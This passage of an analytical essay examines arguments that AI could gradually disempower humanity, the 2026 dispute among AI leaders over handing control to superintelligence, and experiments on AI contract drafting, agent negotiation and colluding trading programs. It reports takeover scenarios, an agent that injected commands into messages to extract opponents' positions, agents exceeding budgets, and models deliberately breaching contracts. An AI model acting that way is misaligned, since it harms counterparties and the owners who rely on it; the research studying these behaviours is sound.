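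One objection is that one institution can correct another. If AI takes people's wages, for instance, the government can tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this moves the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend on the government for their income at a time when the government no longer depended on their taxes.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have little say over where resources go. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AI-run activities outbid them for land and energy. Rising wages could be a misleading early sign, since in a simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete.

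The paper calls the loss "effectively irreversible" but leaves the point of no return as a question for research. That is honest, but it makes the argument hard to refute, because a year without a catastrophe doesn't count against it. The proposed measurements would help test it, especially the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount these systems spend unsupervised. Kulveit and colleagues also quote Critch's 2024 forecast of an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI of general human ability in a way that led to extinction. This is a personal judgement, and others who accept the mechanism could reasonably give a far lower figure.

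### Does competition punish human oversight?

Much of the disagreement is about three empirical claims: that firms that keep people involved lose out to competitors, that skills fade when people stop using them, and that delegation eventually becomes impractical to reverse. Each could be true in some industries but not others.

Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons why companies might prefer AI systems to human workers. Companies can copy AI systems, run them day and night and retrain them quickly. Employing people also means paying payroll taxes and following minimum wage and safety rules that do not apply to software.

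How much this matters depends on the size of the growth penalty for keeping human oversight, which none of the three accounts measures. If half of an industry keeps oversight and grows by 3% a year while the other half drops it and grows by 5%, the overseen firms still have 38% of the market after 25 years. If the other half grows by 13% a year instead, they have 9%. There would be decades to change the rules if the penalty were small, but very little time if it were large.

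The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rearrange their work around a new technology and are slow to do so where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect directing and supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work. They argue that competition often rewards companies for keeping AI under control, since a system that its owner cannot control is a poor product. One of their examples is self-driving cars, where Uber and Cruise gave up their robotaxi efforts after serious accidents while the more cautious Waymo expanded.

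This reply is strong where failures are visible, as car crashes are, and the company pays for them. But if an AI agent overpays a supplier by 4%, the error may go unnoticed for years, and an agent that harms people outside the contract may cost its operator nothing. Regulation can correct for that, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on markets alone.

Their timescale looks less secure for some kinds of work. Anthropic said that its model Claude already wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). An AI developer is probably among the fastest adopters, so this figure is a poor guide to how quickly hospitals or town councils will change. Writing code is also different from deciding what to build. Still, the change has taken years rather than decades in at least one skilled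 occupation.

### Fading skills and two loops

Brunnermeier gives two reasons why delegation might lead to more delegation. In what he calls the learning loop, people who delegate more also reveal more to AI companies through their prompts. The companies use this to improve their systems, so people delegate more. He cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who observed that customers now hand over proprietary knowledge before they receive an answer. In the complexity loop, many AI agents interact in ways that people cannot follow, so people delegate the job of following them to AI, which adds more agents.

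His theory centres on the gap between what AI systems understand and what society understands, and both loops widen that gap. He argues that beyond a tipping point the gap would grow by itself, because regulators would no longer understand enough to write useful rules.

Invented numbers show how such a point could arise. Let the loops widen the gap by 20% a year, while research and new institutions close it by 10 units a year:

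next year's gap = 1.2 × this year's gap − 10.

The tipping point is then 50. A gap of 40 shrinks to 38 and then to 35.6, while a gap of 60 grows to 62 and then to 64.4. But if society could close 13 units a year, the gap of 60 would also shrink. Brunnermeier likewise says that society can contain the gap by learning faster, without slowing innovation. Nobody has measured the gap, so nobody knows whether a tipping point exists or, if it does, which side of it we are on.

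Skills could fade before AI takes over a task. Kulveit and colleagues note that people have less reason to train for work that they expect AI to do soon. Brunnermeier observes that satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their way without it, but he also cites research showing that Go players became better and more original after AlphaGo's victory. This is probably because Go players kept playing, whereas drivers stopped navigating. If so, a purchasing manager may get better at negotiating by working alongside an AI agent, but not by only receiving the invoices for its deals.

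A broader objection is that no one has ever fully understood markets, bureaucracies or large companies, yet people have kept some control because they can judge results, change suppliers and vote governments out. I think this defeats the claim that complexity alone ends human control. It is much weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, because their main argument does not assume that anyone understood these systems. They argue that the systems relied on people, who could refuse to cooperate and needed food.

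### The cost of going back

It is harder to stop relying on a system once the alternative has disappeared. Brunnermeier's best example is cash. Cash machines, depots and transport networks fall into disuse as people switch to electronic payments, and nobody can rebuild them quickly after a cyberattack. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, card payments failed and only cash worked.

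A company might have good financial reasons to give up its own fallback. Suppose closing its human purchasing team would save $900,000 a year, but each year there is a 2% chance that its AI agents fail so badly that, without the team, it would lose $20 million. Its expected loss is $400,000 a year, so it gains by closing the team. If the same failure would also cost suppliers and customers $40 million, the total expected loss is $1.2 million a year, which is more than the saving. The team is then worth keeping overall, but the company has no reason to count the losses of its suppliers and customers.

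Dependence is worse if a few AI companies supply everyone, because a single fault reaches all their customers at once and nobody can easily move elsewhere. Brunnermeier wants customers to be able to switch to rival models and to earlier versions.

The cash example also suggests an answer to the pessimists. Several central banks pay to maintain emergency cash capacity because private firms would let it disappear. Brunnermeier's proposal to keep separate markets as a human fallback applies the same idea to trading. But such measures cost money, and Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to try harder to get around safeguards that sacrifice more value. A country that is alone in adopting safeguards may also fall behind others.

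In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts like this leave out politics. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although historically people have resisted technologies, reinterpreted them and fought over them. He regards the approach as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts.

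Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise. They reply that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. But they treat opposition mainly as something to overcome, and Jedlička is right that opposition might succeed. His criticism makes a gradual loss of control less likely, but not impossible. He also expects that the anticipation of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict, so his view is not especially reassuring.

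### The dispute of November 2026

AI company leaders began arguing in public about a more deliberate version of the same outcome, in which people knowingly give authority to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that AI would take over as the driving force of society, and he urged them to reject it. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He published a version of the lecture on November 18 as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), presenting it as his own view, not necessarily OpenAI's.

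*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) gives an example of someone who holds the competition premise as a personal conviction. An unnamed employee of a large AI company said that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but that after superintelligence "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go".

On November 25, the dispute turned to Anthropic. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some of the company's employees believe humanity will, and often should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge",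 even if people made worse decisions.

Rival executives disagreed without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

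Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to "surrender human free will" and saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Mills (2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*) reported that he opposes handing over governance but thinks more autonomy is clearly desirable in many individual tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI by itself. He accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026, *Amodei says he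 does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

The Straits Times noted that Amodei's denial did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. The evidence about Amodei is mixed. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". That goes well beyond letting AI drive a car, but he presented it as one possibility and added that the distribution could derive from human values.

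Amodei's distinction between governing and doing single tasks makes clear what he wants, but it does not answer Christiano, Critch or Kulveit and colleagues. In their accounts, people hand over single tasks, each for a good reason, until those who formally govern have little left to decide, even though nobody has handed over governance itself. His rivals' statements have the same weakness, since a company can favour human agency and still sell software that replaces managers.

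OpenAI went further on November 30 with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for people to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They want AI companies to agree on the limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. An agreement among competitors is the kind of remedy needed if Critch is right, because no company would have to hold back alone. But a limit on capability would not stop firms from delegating more and more to the systems it allows.

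The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that most leaders of AI companies know a handover of control to AI is deeply unwanted but "do not have a better solution". He knows of only one plan that avoids a handover without being at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

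## Experiments on drafting and negotiating contracts

The arguments about a gradual loss of control depend on AI systems doing delegated work well or cheaply enough to be worth using. Researchers can test this on contracts by comparing a model's draft with a lawyer's, or by having two agents bargain in a simulated market and seeing which gets the better price. So far, the best models draft about as reliably as lawyers but are much worse at reviewing what the other side has written. When they negotiate, they reach agreement easily but sometimes accept bad terms.

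### Drafting compared with reviewing

LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports the most direct comparison of drafting by lawyers and AI tools. LegalBenchmarks.ai gave 30 real drafting tasks to lawyers and 13 AI tools, and assessed 450 results. Lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time. The best lawyer did so on 21 of the 30 tasks (70%) and the best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 22 (73.3%), a difference of one task.

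Other comparisons also favour AI. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) describes an earlier test by the same researchers, in which models reviewed contracts at least as accurately as junior lawyers, faster and at lower cost. Stanford University (2026) announced a study in which 16 law professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons of answers to students' questions on contract law. They preferred the AI answer to another professor's 75% of the time. But a student's question already points to the issue that a contract reviewer would have to find.

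Spotting the issues in a clause seems to be harder for models than drafting a contract from agreed terms. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which describes a model specialised in Japanese law, tests the two tasks separately. For drafting, the model receives a list of agreed terms and writes the contract. For review, it receives one clause proposed by the counterparty, lists the risks, suggests points to negotiate and rewrites the clause. Each review is graded against a checklist of three to six points based on an official commentary. A version of the model trained further on contracts scored 83% on the agreed terms, though on only six contracts, and found 24% of the review points. Anthropic's Claude Opus found 47.5% of the review points, but may have had an advantage because a Claude Opus model did the grading.

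People who draft contracts without a lawyer may still sense that they need one to review the result. Nenadic mentions a man in Florida who used ChatGPT to sell his home and a New York Times journalist who ran a related experiment. Both hired a lawyer to review the contract.

*Crosby-micro1 RedlineBench* tests AI models on redlining, the practice of marking changes in a draft and sending it back. Attorneys negotiated three simulated software deals between a small company and a much larger customer, over four alternating turns. At each turn, they listed the decisions they thought most important. Four AI models then took the same turns, and a panel of three language models graded the results against the attorneys' lists. GPT-5.5 came first with 50.5%, and the other three scored between 44% and 47%.

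All four scored lowest on the opening turn, from 18% to 30%, when they had a clean document and had to decide for themselves what to change. The attorneys agreed most on this turn, so differences in taste probably don't explain the low scores.

The models also accepted the counterparty's changes too readily, so a counterparty could get a bad term through simply by proposing it. They passed 80–99% of the items where the attorneys wanted to accept the change, but only 6–50% of those where the attorneys wanted to reject it. This partly explains why all four models scored above 80% for closing deals, since a model that accepted everything would pass every "accept" item. The bias was largest in a deal that the instructions described as a must-win, but it also appeared in the two deals without that instruction.

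A second attorney marked against the first attorney's list would also lose points, so a score of 50% does not mean that GPT-5.5 is half as good as a lawyer. Crosby and micro1 do not report a second attorney's score.

### Flaws that no single clause contains

*Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), which tested four small models on 22 types of clause, warns that polished wording can hide legal errors. A privacy clause, for instance, may confuse the duties of the company that decides how to use personal data with those of the company that processes it. A specialist can spot this mistake by reading the clause alone, but can find some other flaws only by reading two clauses together.

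Suppose a company pays $120,000 a year for the software that runs its warehouse, under a contract with these terms:

> 5. The Customer shall pay the annual fee in full on 1 January.
>
> 14. The Supplier's total liability for any claim shall not exceed the fees that the Customer paid in the three months before the claim arose.

Both clauses look ordinary, but together they can leave the supplier owing nothing. The customer pays everything on one day, so if the software fails in August, the customer has paid nothing in the previous three months. Someone reading clause 14 alone would probably expect a limit of about $30,000, or three months' worth of fees. A court might read the clause more generously, but the customer would have to sue to find out.

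A system that checks each clause separately will pass both clauses, however accurate it is. The problem could arise during the negotiation. If the original terms were monthly payment, clause 14 set a limit of $30,000. An agent that then agreed to annual payment in return for a discount would have removed the customer's protection without changing clause 14.

Checking every pair of clauses would catch this problem, but the number of pairs grows quickly. A contract with 40 clauses has 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, and one with 80 clauses has 3,160. Some flaws involve three or more clauses.

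*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) tested whether models could find flaws of this kind in legislation. Lawyers spent three to ten hours on each puzzle, making small, plausible changes to existing laws that broke something important. In one puzzle, they narrowed some definitions so that duties elsewhere in the law no longer covered conduct people would expect it to prohibit. The new definitions still fitted the ordinary meaning of the words.

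Six models received both the original and the altered text, cut down to the relevant sections, and had to explain what had gone wrong. The best, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10% of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 points, and the worst succeeded less than 2% of the time. Sadler and Sherburn expected legal experts to do much better but report no human scores. Each puzzle had only one accepted answer, so a model got no credit for finding a different real flaw. The models date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence of what models from late 2026 can do.

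People planted the flaws in the contracts used in this study, so it did not test whether models can write them. Finding flaws and writing them are probably related skills, since both require tracing how a change to one clause affects the rest of the contract. If so, better models would help both careful reviewers and counterparties who want to hide something.

### Longer contracts and cheaper objections

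Even billion-dollar contracts contain vague phrases such as "reasonable care". *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) explains why, drawing on work by the economists Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, who separate the cost of writing a term from the cost of proving a breach. If a contract distinguishes ten levels of performance, adding an eleventh means writing rules that separate it from each of the others, so the drafting work grows roughly with the square of the number of levels. Each new level also adds less value than the last, so even a small drafting cost makes it sensible to stop early. Cheap AI drafting should let the parties specify more levels.

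A simple calculation suggests how much more detailed contracts would become as drafting gets cheaper. Suppose drafting *n* levels costs *cn*² and the remaining vagueness costs *L*/*n*². The total is lowest when *n*⁴ = *L*/*c*. If AI makes drafting sixteen times cheaper, the best number of levels only doubles, but the number of rules, which grows with *n*², quadruples, so the contract's length increases more than its precision.

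In this theory the extra detail is worth having. But the party that writes the contract doesn't bear the burden of the other party's reading time. When a page takes almost no effort to write and ten minutes to read, the writer has little reason to leave it out, and more people will sign without reading.

The redlining results are limited evidence of this. The attorneys' edits averaged 101 characters, while the models' averages ranged from 318 to 518. Accounting for the number of edits, the models changed 1.7 to 4.6 times as much text per task as the attorneys did. They often replaced large parts of a paragraph where an attorney would have changed a few words. This gave the other side more to check, even if the contract did not become longer.

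AI can also make contracts easier to read and contest. *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, a post by the legal blogger profhoffman, describes a New York tenant whose landlord raised her rent days after she complained about two years of broken laundry machines. She used ChatGPT to write a letter arguing that the increase was retaliation, and got the machines fixed. A reader of the post added that every extra term gives an AI more chances to argue that two terms conflict. Long contracts could then become a liability for the firms that write them.

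Profhoffman expects firms to respond by making the grounds for refusing a claim vaguer, with phrases such as "in the landlord's reasonable judgment", because a consumer rarely has the facts to challenge such a judgment. Firms would also make procedures stricter, for example with short deadlines for giving notice. A well-written letter loses some of its force when anyone can produce one, because the recipient can no longer infer from it that the sender has the money and determination to go further. The outcome then depends largely on whether regulators and small claims courts can handle the complaints.

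The reply is convincing where readers know what to ask, as when a tenant asks when the landlord can raise the rent. It is weaker for the warehouse contract, because the customer has no reason to ask how clause 5 affects clause 14. A reader whose AI misses the problem may also feel safer signing than someone who has not checked.

### Agents bargaining with agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Each agent negotiated with every other agent, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Some were over the price of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and others were over a tenancy or a job, where both sides could gain by trading concessions. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came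 from their instructions.

Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals, and so earned more points overall in the tenancy and job negotiations. When they reached a deal, though, they got less from it, while dominant agents got more. These are correlations, because participants chose their own instructions and the warm instructions may have been better in other ways. The best all-round agent worked out its aims, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating, and reached agreement 81% of the time.

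The agent that claimed the most value for itself did so by slipping commands into its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 4% for how it treated them, but the negotiations were single encounters, so a bad reputation could not affect its later deals.

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, built 1,764 scenarios to test whether AI agents follow the legal duties of human agents, including loyalty, confidentiality and staying within their authority. In tests with simple rule-based agents, a single sentence revealing the owner's limit wiped out all the agent's gains from negotiating. Liu programmed the counterparty to respond to such disclosures in a fixed way, so the result shows how much damage a leak can do but doesn't measure how often language models leak.

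AI models sometimes leak private information when they negotiate. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and houses, using real retail prices. Each buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% below the seller's estimated cost to 20% above the retail price. The researchers told buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but some did so when the seller asked. The seller then aimed for that figure, and some buyers paid more than the retail price.

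Some agents also ignored their limits. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, went over budget at a rate of about 12%, compared with under 3% for OpenAI's o3. Others kept haggling after the seller named a final price, until they ran out of rounds. Buyers with generous budgets tended to settle early, and the average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across budgets. Part of that gap is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount.

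A payment system that rejects payments over budget would prevent overspending but would not stop the agent from settling early. An operator might do better to enforce the budget in the payment system and give the agent a lower target.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated what a weaker agent costs its owner. They started from deals in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the study, played both buyer and seller. Replacing the seller with the much older GPT-3.5 lowered the average price by 14%, while replacing the buyer instead raised it by 2%. These figures come from 39 cases with an average price of about $1.4 million, so they mostly reflect house sales.

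A market with many sellers creates other problems. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market built mainly by Microsoft researchers, with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. The customers wanted particular dishes and amenities from a restaurant, or particular services from a contractor. The researchers measured each customer's gain as

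gain = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set the value at twice the average price. A customer who pays $20 for a typical $20 meal therefore gains $20 if everything fits, and loses $20 if the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating the customer asked for.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. They did worse with a more realistic search. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

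Every model favoured the first offer. Agents chose it between 60% and 100% of the time and seldom chose the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Accepting the first offer does harm only if a later one is better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that with longer lists, agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early offers. The simulated businesses could not learn from experience, but real ones would soon discover that a quick reply won more business than a good price.

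Fake awards and invented customer reviews also led GPT-4o and some smaller models to buy from the businesses that used them, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The experiments described so far used simulated goods, but in Anthropic's Project Deal, agents traded employees' real belongings. The weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sold a broken folding bike for $38. In another run, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. As a buyer, Opus paid $2.45 less per item on average, and the median price was $12.

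The owners' rankings of their results only weakly reflected this gap. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference in Project Deal, but instructions decided the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues. These results are compatible because the contestants all used the same model and had days to refine their instructions, while Anthropic's employees gave theirs in interviews of under ten minutes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which results varied substantially with the person who delegated. An operator with a weak model would probably gain more from switching to a better one than from telling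 the weak one to bargain aggressively.

### Keeping the agreement

Most of these experiments end when the parties agree. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) also tested whether agents keep their contracts. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiated catering contracts lasting 11 simulated weeks. In the harder versions, ingredient prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing.

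The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15.1% of the contracts could be expected to leave one side worse off than no deal. In one highly uncertain version, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple programmed negotiator that kept its own information private did better.

The agents wrote contingency clauses, such as one that lets the supplier make up a missed delivery the following week, only when the researchers told them to. They could have added a clause with almost no effort, so this counts against the idea that easier drafting will by itself produce more complete contracts. The clauses they did add made the contracts hardly any easier to fulfil.

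To test contract performance separately, Sajja and Zimmermann gave the agents 180 ready-made contracts and a programmed counterparty that fulfilled each contract as long as they did. The agents still broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate as a customer, typically breaking the contract by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. It ended up about 6% better off than a programmed customer that honoured the contract. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not reduce breaches.

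The researchers had told the agents only to maximise their own gain, in a world with no courts and no reputation to lose. A selfish person would also keep the last payment under those conditions. When the researchers forbade agents to break the contract first, or said that the parties would deal with each other again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Operators can therefore prevent many breaches, but these instructions often reduced the agents' gains, so some operators may choose not to give them.

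Telling an agent that it will meet the counterparty again is a poor substitute for a long relationship. A real caterer whose costs doubled could ask to renegotiate, and a customer of ten years might agree because it wanted the caterer to survive, but the simulation allowed no contact after signing. The stakes were also imaginary in the simulation and small in Project Deal, whereas companies that already automate supplier negotiations could lose real supply relationships.

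None of these tests tracks a contract long enough for a serious dispute to arise. In the warehouse example, nobody would discover the problem with the liability limit until the software failed, perhaps in the fourth year, and by then the supplier might have used the same wording with hundreds of customers. Researchers could get evidence sooner by giving models and lawyers old contracts that ended in court, without the outcome, and checking whether they find the term that caused the dispute. They would need cases that the models had not seen in training.

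## Experiments and simulations with AI traders

A trade makes or loses money almost at once, whereas a badly drafted contract clause may cause no trouble for years. Researchers can therefore run trading programs against each other for millions of rounds and watch what they learn. In these simulations, simple learning programs often end up competing less than they could, without being told to. Language models behave less consistently. Almost all of this evidence comes from artificial markets, and it is unclear how much of it applies to real ones.

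### How a trading program learns

Many of the experiments use Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimated values, one for each action in each situation. A situation might be that an asset is worth more than usual and that the last price barely moved, and an action might be to buy 300 units. After each trade, the program changes one entry in the table:

new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best value in the next situation).

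Here *α* sets how much the latest result counts, and *ρ* sets how much future profit counts. Suppose an entry is 50, the trade earns 30, and the best entry for the next situation is 40. With *α* = 0.01 and *ρ* = 0.95, the latest result is worth 30 + 0.95 × 40 = 68, so the entry rises to 50.18.

The program usually takes the action with the highest value in the table. Occasionally it takes a random one, in case an action with a low value is better than estimated, and these random choices become rarer as training goes on. Nothing in the table represents rivals or the rules of the market.

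A language-model trader does not use such a table. Software sends the model instructions, recent news, prices and the account's holdings, and the model writes a reply containing an order, which the software then places. The numbers inside the model usually stay fixed while it trades, though the software may add a record of past trades to the next request. The trader can trade sensibly from the first round, but its operator has no table of values to inspect when it sells unexpectedly.

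### Why holding back can pay

Tacit collusion means keeping prices or profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Suppose two traders each earn 10 per round by placing small orders. Either of them could place a large order and take 16 once, but from then on both would trade heavily and earn 4 per round. If a trader gives each round *δ* times the weight of the one before, holding back is worth 10/(1 − *δ*) in total, and taking the 16 is worth 16 + 4*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Holding back pays when

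10/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 16 + 4*δ*/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 0.5.

At *δ* = 0.9, for instance, holding back is worth 100 and taking the 16 is worth only 52.

This assumes that each trader sees what the other did. On an exchange, a trader may see only the price, which also moves for other reasons. Let *q* be the chance that a large order sets off the heavy trading, and *p* the chance that random price movements set it off when both traders have held back. The condition becomes *δ*(1 + *q* − 2*p*) ≥ 1. If *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.1, *δ* must be at least 0.59. If *q* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.4, no *δ* below 1 is enough, so a noisy market can rule out this kind of collusion however patient the traders are.

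### Two informed programs in a simulated market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning programs would find such an arrangement on their own. In each round of their basic set-up, two programs see exactly what a new asset will be worth at the end of the round and choose how much to buy or sell. A "noise trader" places random orders. Other investors ignore news and buy more when the price is low. A market maker sees the combined orders of the programs and the noise trader and sets a price, balancing the cost of holding stock against the risk of mispricing the asset. Each program also sees the last round's price and value. With 15 order sizes to choose from, its table has 46,500 entries.

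The paper's formulas show how profits and prices differ between competition and a perfect cartel. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than average, and each unit bought raises the price by $1. If two programs compete, each buys 4 units, the price rises by $8, and each earns 4 × $4 = $16. In a cartel, each would buy 3 units, the price would rise by only $6, and each would earn 3 × $6 = $18. Each program would have an incentive to cheat, because it could earn $20.25 by buying 4.5 units while the other kept to 3. The cartel also leaves the price $6 below the asset's value, compared with $4 under competition.

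The researchers ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment, each lasting until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. When there was little noise and many investors ignored news, the programs gained about three-quarters of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make. That raised their profits about 10% above the competitive level.

To find out what sustained these profits, Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more heavily for a single round. It gained at the other's expense, but in the next round both programs traded heavily and both lost by it. The researchers also disturbed the price with extra random orders. A disturbance equal to 0.25% of a program's usual order had no effect on average, while disturbances of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% set off similarly heavy trading, which faded after about two rounds. When the researchers stopped giving the programs the last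 price, the extra profit disappeared. This result is the study's most convincing because it shows that the programs needed the price to keep each other from trading heavily.

The programs can learn this without reasoning about each other. Early in training, when most orders are random, heavy trading earns the most. It earns less once both programs trade heavily, and through occasional random choices they find that small orders do better after a moderate price move. Small orders keep the next price move moderate, so the programs keep placing them. After a large price move, heavy trading still has the highest value in the table, and this works as a punishment although no one designed it as one.

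### Collusion through bad luck

In a very noisy market, the programs also earned more than competitive profits, but through what Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". A program that buys heavily just as the noise trader is buying pays a high price and takes a large loss. It then lowers its estimate of the profit from heavy buying and seldom tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky profit has no lasting effect, because the program repeats the trade until ordinary results correct the estimate. Luck affects large orders more, so the programs gradually abandon them. Both end up trading cautiously, which happens to benefit them both. When the researchers forced one program to trade heavily in this market, the other did not react.

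When few investors ignored news, the same learning bias dominated at every level of noise. The market maker then focused on pricing the asset correctly, and prices revealed little about what the other program had done.

Under both mechanisms, more collusion went with lower liquidity, larger pricing errors and prices that revealed less about the asset. Prices revealed less because the programs traded less on what they knew, whereas Brunnermeier's theory of unreadable prices is about traders who cannot decode what an AI agent's orders mean. Adding informed traders reduced collusion under both mechanisms. Noise weakened collusion by punishment but strengthened collusion by bad luck, so a change that made prices clearer could reduce collusion in one market and increase it in another.

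In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", which by his count appears in some form 322 times in the paper. He asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements. His objection is fair for the noisy market, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that an influential earlier definition might exclude that case. It is weaker for the quiet market, where the programs punished each other for trading heavily. Other investors face worse prices in both markets.

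### A run on a fund

Brunnermeier cites *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, as evidence that Q-learning programs coordinate more than language models do. He cites it in a discussion of collusion, but the experiment is about investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a fund.

In the simulated fund, 30 of the 50 investors may withdraw early and receive $1 each. The fund has to sell $1.25 of assets to pay out each dollar, so withdrawals hurt the investors who stay. If *W* investors withdraw, each one who stays receives

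2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*),

where *θ* measures how well the fund's investments are doing. At *θ* = 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody withdraws, but only about $0.79 if the other 29 do. It is therefore best to stay if everyone else stays and to withdraw if everyone else withdraws.

The researchers trained Q-learning programs for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. The programs consistently all withdrew when *θ* was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. To simulate 30 language-model investors, the researchers sent the same request 30 separate times to DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, and ran the whole test three times. These investors made the same choice when *θ* was very low or very high, but between about 0.5 and 0.77 some withdrew and others stayed. Their written reasoning usually contained the right arithmetic but different guesses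 about what the others would do.

The results so far support Brunnermeier's summary. But when each investor received only a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ*, the language models all followed nearly the same cut-off, close to the one predicted by theory. When the estimates were less accurate, the Q-learning programs withdrew too often and no longer made the same choices together. Which kind of system coordinates better therefore depends on what the investors know.

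Coordination also made the Q-learning programs worse off in one version. The researchers let the fund pay double with probability *θ* and nothing otherwise, which left the average return unchanged. The language models behaved almost as before, but the Q-learning programs withdrew at values of *θ* up to roughly 0.85, where staying would have paid $1.70 on average if everyone had stayed. Each default lowered the value their tables assigned to staying, and they then stayed too rarely to correct it. The same bias appeared in the noisy trading market, but the programs there profited from it.

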